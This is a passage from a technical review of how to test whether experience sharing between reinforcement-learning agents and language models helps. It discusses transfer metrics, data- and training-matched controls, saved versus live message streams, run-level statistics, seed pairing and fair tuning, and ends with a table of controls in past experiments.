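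| ALFWorld | Qwen3.8-27B | 274 | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 50.0% | 53.3% |

These leads amount to 12, 6, 11 and 2 tasks. In another experiment, Li and colleagues changed two settings that turned out not to affect which lessons the agents received, yet the number of tasks solved varied between 21 and 26 out of 45. This suggests that chance alone can change such results by several tasks, so a lead of 12 tasks in 301 is weak evidence.

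Adding memory can also lower an agent's score. With GPT-5.6 Luna, all five competing memory systems scored between 41.9% and 47.5%, below the agent without memory. In this test, lessons from other agents were more useful than an agent's own. XferAgent scored 50.8% when agents could use only shared lessons and 46.8% when they could use only their own.

The memories were fixed before these tests began, so the results concern offline transfer. In a separate test, agents attempted the same 165 GAIA tasks three times and updated their memories after each attempt. The share of tasks solved at least once rose from 56.4% to 67.9% and then 74.5%. An agent without memory solved 52.1% in one attempt. More attempts would have raised its total too, so the test doesn't show how much the lessons contributed.

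Li and colleagues also varied the number of agents contributing lessons, while a single agent answered all the test questions. That agent's average accuracy across three difficulty levels rose from 40.4% with two contributors to 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. Each contributor learned from 20 tasks, so the amount of experience also quadrupled, from 40 tasks to 160. A single agent that had learned from 160 tasks on its own might have done just as well.

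## How to test whether sharing helps

In most experiments, sharing changes several things at once. A learner that shares usually trains on more data than one that doesn't, often makes more updates, and may get a better selection of experience. An experimenter has to decide what counts as help before working out which difference matters.

### Measures that can disagree

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe several ways to compare the learning curve of an agent that receives knowledge with that of an agent that doesn't:

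- Early advantage: how much better the receiver performs at the start.
- Time to threshold: how much sooner it reaches a chosen score.
- Final performance: how much better it is when training ends.
- Total reward: how much more reward it collects during training, which is the area under the learning curve.

Taylor and Stone measure the early advantage before the receiver has learned anything in its new task. In online transfer, all the learners start from scratch and have nothing to send, so that advantage is always zero. The experimenter has to choose an early checkpoint and measure the advantage there instead.

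Suppose two learners each train for 1,000,000 steps and are scored by their reward per 1,000 steps. The learner that shares experience improves steadily from 0 to 60 over 300,000 steps and then stops improving. The learner that doesn't share takes 800,000 steps to go from 0 to 80.

| Measure | With sharing | Without sharing | Which is better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Score after 100,000 steps | 20 | 10 | Sharing |
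| Steps to reach a score of 40 | 200,000 | 400,000 | Sharing |
| Steps to reach a score of 70 | Never | 700,000 | No sharing |
| Final score | 60 | 80 | No sharing |
| Total reward | 51,000 | 48,000 | Sharing |

The choice of threshold alone can determine whether sharing appears to help, so the experimenter should set it before seeing the curves. Which learner has the higher total reward depends on when training stops. The two totals are equal after 1,150,000 steps, and from then on the learner without sharing has the higher total.

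Taylor and Stone also describe a transfer ratio, the difference in total reward divided by the total without transfer. Here it is 3,000/48,000, or about 6%. If the environment paid both agents an extra 52 per 1,000 steps regardless of their actions, the difference would still be 3,000 but the ratio would fall to 3%. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures because none is enough alone. Total reward matters most for agents that do useful work while they learn, and final performance matters most for agents that start work only after training.

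"Final" can also mean either the last policy or the best one saved during training. Christianos and colleagues used the best saved model from each run for their 2020 table of returns. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that switching between these conventions could change a score on a set of Atari games by more than the real difference between two algorithms. Picking the highest of many noisy test scores favours policies that got lucky. The protocol in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by retesting the best policy over 320 episodes, ten times the usual number.

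### Counting the data

Learning curves usually show steps per agent, so they don't show how much data the group used in total. Suppose one learner alone needs 1,000,000 steps to reach a target score, and four independent learners also need 1,000,000 steps each. The table shows three possible results for four learners that share experience.

| Steps per sharing learner | Steps for all four | Time saved | Data used, compared with one learner |
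|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 400,000 | 1,600,000 | 60% | 60% more |
| 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 75% | The same |
| 200,000 | 800,000 | 80% | 20% less |

Suppose one agent needs 1,000,000 steps to learn a task, and four agents that share experience need 250,000 steps each. The four save time but use the same amount of data, so pooling their records is enough to explain the result. If they need 400,000 steps each, they still save time but use more data than the single agent. If they need only 200,000 each, sharing adds something beyond pooling, perhaps because 800,000 records from four different policies cover more of the environment than 1,000,000 from one.

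For $N$ learners, the comparison comes down to one ratio:

$$E = \frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{N\,T_{\text{sharing}}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps each learner needs. The values of $E$ in the table are 0.625, 1 and 1.25. The pairs of pole-balancing agents that Souza and colleagues trained in 2019 had a ratio of about 1.03. SEAC's learning curves in the warehouse began to rise after about $1/N$ of the steps, so the ratio for the start of learning was about 1.

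If one good policy is enough, the right comparison is a single learner, because an engineer can copy its policy to all four agents. If the engineer needs four different policies, the right comparison is four independent learners, which take 4,000,000 steps in total. Sharing uses less data than that in every row.

The result also depends on which of the four learners has to reach the target. Suppose a lone learner's time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 600,000 and 1,400,000 steps. The average is 1,000,000, but the fastest of four independent learners takes only 760,000 on average. If the experimenter records only the time of the first sharer to succeed, the group appears 24% faster than a lone learner even if sharing does nothing. Using the average time across the group avoids this bias.

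The ratio leaves out computation. Four learners that each train on the same 1,000,000 records do about four times as much training as one learner. For language models, it makes more sense to count answers than steps. Liu and colleagues gave every model the same batch of prompts at each step, so a peer added answers but no new prompts. If two models each write five answers per prompt, the single model they are compared with would write ten.

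### When one learner can't do the task alone

Some tasks require a team, so nobody can measure how long a single learner would need. In Pursuit, for example, where Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested SUPER, it takes at least two agents to catch a target.

A team without sharing can serve as the comparison if its members get more data of their own. With four agents, the sharing team acts in one copy of the environment, and each learner trains on four records per step, one of its own and three from its partners. The team without sharing acts in four copies at once, so each learner also trains on four records per step, all its own. Both teams make the same number of updates, and an agent's partners have trained for equally long in both.

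This comparison uses four times as many environment steps, but it measures how useful borrowed records are compared with a learner's own. If the teams do equally well, borrowed records are as good as a learner's own. If the sharers do worse, but still better than an independent team in a single copy, borrowed records help, but less than extra records of their own would. If the sharers do better, the extra data can't fully explain the benefit of sharing.

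Letting the independent team train four times as long would be simpler, but its agents would also make four times as many updates, and each would face partners that had changed for longer. Christianos and colleagues used a shared network partly to check whether SEAC's agents simply benefited from more data. That network trained on every agent's records, but it also forced all the agents to follow one policy, which could itself lower their score.

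### A control for each question

Each possible explanation for a gain needs its own comparison.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does the learner just have more data? | A learner that collects the same total amount by itself |
| Does it just make more updates? | A learner that replays its own records for the same number of updates |
| Does it matter which items the agents share? | Learners that receive equally many random items from the same source |
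| Does the content of a message matter? | Learners that receive messages of the same size without the useful content |
| Must the source be learning at the same time? | A learner that receives a saved stream of messages |

An experimenter can arrange several of these comparisons in a sequence in which each version changes one thing. Suppose a lone learner scores 50. It scores 54 with extra updates on its own records, 57 when random records from a peer replace those replays, and 63 with selected records from the peer. Of the 13-point gain, four points come from the extra updates, three from using a peer's data, and six from selection. Without the intermediate versions, the experimenter might credit all 13 to the selection rule.

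Useful content is hard to remove from messages without putting something harmful in its place. Swapping the rewards between transitions, for example, creates false records. If a learner scores 50 alone, 50 with real records and 40 with false ones, it does ten points better with real records than with false ones even though sharing didn't help. The experiment therefore still needs learners that don't share.

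In the gated transfer that Liu and colleagues tested, a harmless replacement for the shared solution would be a peer's correct solution to a different problem, along with that problem. The learner would still train on a correct answer from its peer, but the answer wouldn't be to a problem it had just failed. If accuracy rose just as much, the gate wouldn't be responsible for the gain.

### Live exchange or a saved stream

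To find out whether agents need to learn at the same time, an experimenter has to change the source from live to saved and leave everything else alone. The offline version that Liu and colleagues tested also changed how the learner trained. A fairer test could work like this:

1. Train two pairs of learners, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and let each pair exchange messages live.
2. Save everything that A1 and A2 send, with the time of each message and anything the receiver needs to use it, such as action probabilities.
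3. Train B1 again from the same random starting weights, but give it the messages from A2. Train B2 again with the messages from A1.
4. Deliver each message at the original time, in the original amount, and use the same update rule.
5. Compare the retrained receivers with the live ones, then repeat with new pairs.

The swap is necessary because B1 might otherwise repeat its first run exactly. If the software is fully deterministic, the same starting weights, random numbers and messages produce the same learner. With the swap, each stream and each set of starting weights appears once in each condition.

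The retrained B1 still learns from a source that was improving and had itself received help. The only difference is that the source can't respond to this receiver. If live and retrained receivers do equally well, that response doesn't matter, and a good archive can replace a live partner. Another version could deliver the whole stream at the start of training. If this does worse than delivering the messages on time, the order matters even though the source doesn't have to be live.

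Jang and colleagues came closest to this design in 2026, when they tested saved solutions. The peers that wrote those solutions had never received help, so they may have been weaker sources than peers in a live exchange.

Some methods require saving more than the messages. In Castagna's algorithm, receivers choose transitions according to their own uncertainty, so a new receiver needs the source's whole buffer as it stood at each transfer. Advice depends on the student's current state, so the experimenter has to save copies of the teacher's network and consult the right copy at each step. If the agents act in the same environment, the new receiver also needs live partners, whose messages the experimenter can block and replace with the saved ones.

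### Why agents in one run don't count separately

Five training runs with eight agents each produce 40 scores, but not 40 independent results. If one agent finds a reward early and tells the others, all eight scores rise together. For $n$ runs of $m$ agents, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two agents' scores in the same run, the number of independent results is roughly

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

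The 40 scores carry as much information as about nine independent scores if the correlation is 0.5, and as five if it is 1. Five runs are too few to estimate the correlation well, so the safest approach is to calculate one score per run and treat the run as the unit of replication.

Agents that share experience aren't independent samples, even if they play in separate copies of a game, because their messages connect them. Counting each agent as a separate sample would make the sharing group's average look more precise than it is. The baseline wouldn't have this problem if its agents learn alone in separate copies. More test episodes can't replace more training runs, because they measure one trained policy more accurately but don't show how the next training run would turn out.

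When the agents in a run compete, the opposing team can't serve as the control group. Suppose two equal teams each win half their matches when neither shares, and the blue team wins 65% when only it shares. Blue's win rate is then 30 points higher than red's, but it rose by only 15 points, and the rest of the gap comes from red's rate falling by 15. If both teams shared, each might win 50% again. The experimenter therefore needs separate runs in which neither team shares, and ideally others in which both do.

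In the 2024 tests of SUPER, only one team shared experience in Battle and Adversarial-Pursuit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues rightly compared that team with the same team in runs without sharing, and got similar results when the opponents kept learning. But they reported only the sharing team's reward. By their description, each tag in Adversarial-Pursuit also earns the predator a point, so the predators lose whatever the prey gain.

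A cooperative team's total return may not show how its agents work together. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, compared nine methods on simulated tasks in which agents had to divide up jobs. Of 121 comparisons where two methods' returns differed by at most 1%, 38 showed at least a twofold difference in how often agents sat idle because a teammate had picked the same job.

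A single measure of teamwork can also mislead. In one warehouse task with four robots, a version of PPO with a centralised critic had far fewer blocked moves than independent PPO because its robots did so little. They made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.71 for independent PPO. Counting both deliveries and blocked moves for each robot could help test the conjecture that sharing improves coordination in SEAC.

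### How many runs are enough

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then checked what researchers would have concluded from fewer runs. With the usual three to five runs, the median score varied so much that the ranking of two algorithms could reverse. In one test, they compared an algorithm with an artificial copy whose scores were 25% higher. Reliably detecting that improvement from medians took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100.

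*CRAX* (2026) describes a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Its developers trained every baseline with 20 random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to score similarly.

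The bootstrap is a common way to calculate an interval. With ten runs, the experimenter draws ten at random, allowing repeats, calculates their average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval. In an experiment on sharing, each draw should be a whole run with all its agents. Agarwal and colleagues recommend drawing separately within each task and then combining the tasks. This worked well with as few as ten runs per task, but with three the intervals were too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap by default, but notes that intervals based on Student's t-distribution can be tighter if the scores meet its assumptions.

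To compare sharing with no sharing, the experimenter needs an interval for the difference between them, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. It is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean, but it can hide a drop in the number of failed runs. Suppose two of eight runs without sharing never find a reward and score 0, while the other six score 50. With sharing, all eight score 50. The interquartile mean is 50 in both cases, while the ordinary mean rises from 37.5 to 50. When rewards are sparse, a report should therefore show the individual runs too.

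Using the same seeds with and without sharing can make the comparison more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, analysed this for simulations with many agents. If both versions vary equally and their scores have a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, pairing is worth as much as multiplying the number of runs by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

When paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison is as precise as one with twice as many unpaired runs. At 0.9, it is as precise as one with ten times as many. Sharma simulated an economy with and without a basic income and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income reduced a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired interval for this reduction was 0.027 to 0.052, while the unpaired interval included zero.

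Sharing may produce lower correlations, because the first borrowed record can change everything a learner does afterwards. Pairing does not make the estimate more precise if the correlation is zero, and makes it less precise if the correlation is negative. Agarwal and colleagues add that a seed doesn't always determine a run, since some computations on graphics processors vary from one run to the next.

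### Choosing tasks and settings fairly

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They also showed that the choice of tasks can change the result of a comparison. The algorithm QMIX did better than another algorithm, VDN, on 14 StarCraft maps, but the difference disappeared on six of those maps (two easy, two medium and two hard).

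Their protocol calls for ten training runs, a fixed set of tasks and the same tuning budget for every method. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still cites it on the need for standardised tests, along with BenchMARL, a software framework built for that purpose. In practice, the number of runs varies. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) reports ten runs per task with bootstrap intervals, while Cardei and colleagues used five.

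Trying many versions of a method also makes it more likely that a useless one will appear to help. Castagna's 2023 experiments included 18 transfer settings in each of two tasks. If 18 useless settings each had an independent 5% chance of appearing to help, at least one would do so 60% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 18, which gives a threshold of about 0.3% for each setting. Alternatively, the experimenter can choose the best setting from one group of runs and test it on new runs.

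*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds. A search often found good settings before it could rank the algorithms reliably, and 25 to 50 trials per algorithm were a useful compromise. In *CRAX*, changing one PPO setting raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had previously outperformed them.

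Sharing changes how much data arrives between updates, so the best learning rate or batch size may change too. In Pursuit, the settings favoured the no-sharing baseline, which put sharing everything at a disadvantage but also makes SUPER's lead over no sharing more convincing. A fair tuning budget gives each version the same total number of trials, including those spent on extra settings such as the fraction of experience to share.

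### Controls in the experiments

The table shows which comparisons the main experiments included. "Independent learners" are the same agents without sharing. "Equal data" means a learner without borrowed data had as much data as one with it, and "equal training" means it did as much training. "Partly" means the comparison was incomplete or also changed something else, and a dash means the comparison doesn't apply.

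Three cases need explanation. For the passive twin, the active agent is the learner without borrowed data. Lin and colleagues compared their group of ten with a single agent but not with independent learners. In the main test of federated averaging, no agent could have learned the whole table alone, so the comparison between a group and a single learner comes only from the mathematical bounds.

| Experiment | Independent learners | Equal data | Equal training | Random selection | Changed content | Saved source |
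|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters sharing episodes, 1993 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Electric cars, 2013 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| SEAC, 2020 | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | No | No |
| Active and passive twins, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Partly |
| Transitions from a temporary teacher, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Federated averaging, 2023 | – | In theory | – | – | No | No |
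| SUPER, 2024 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ten learners with one buffer, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | – | No | No |
| Gated transfer between language models, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| HACPO, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No | Partly |
| GRAFT, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
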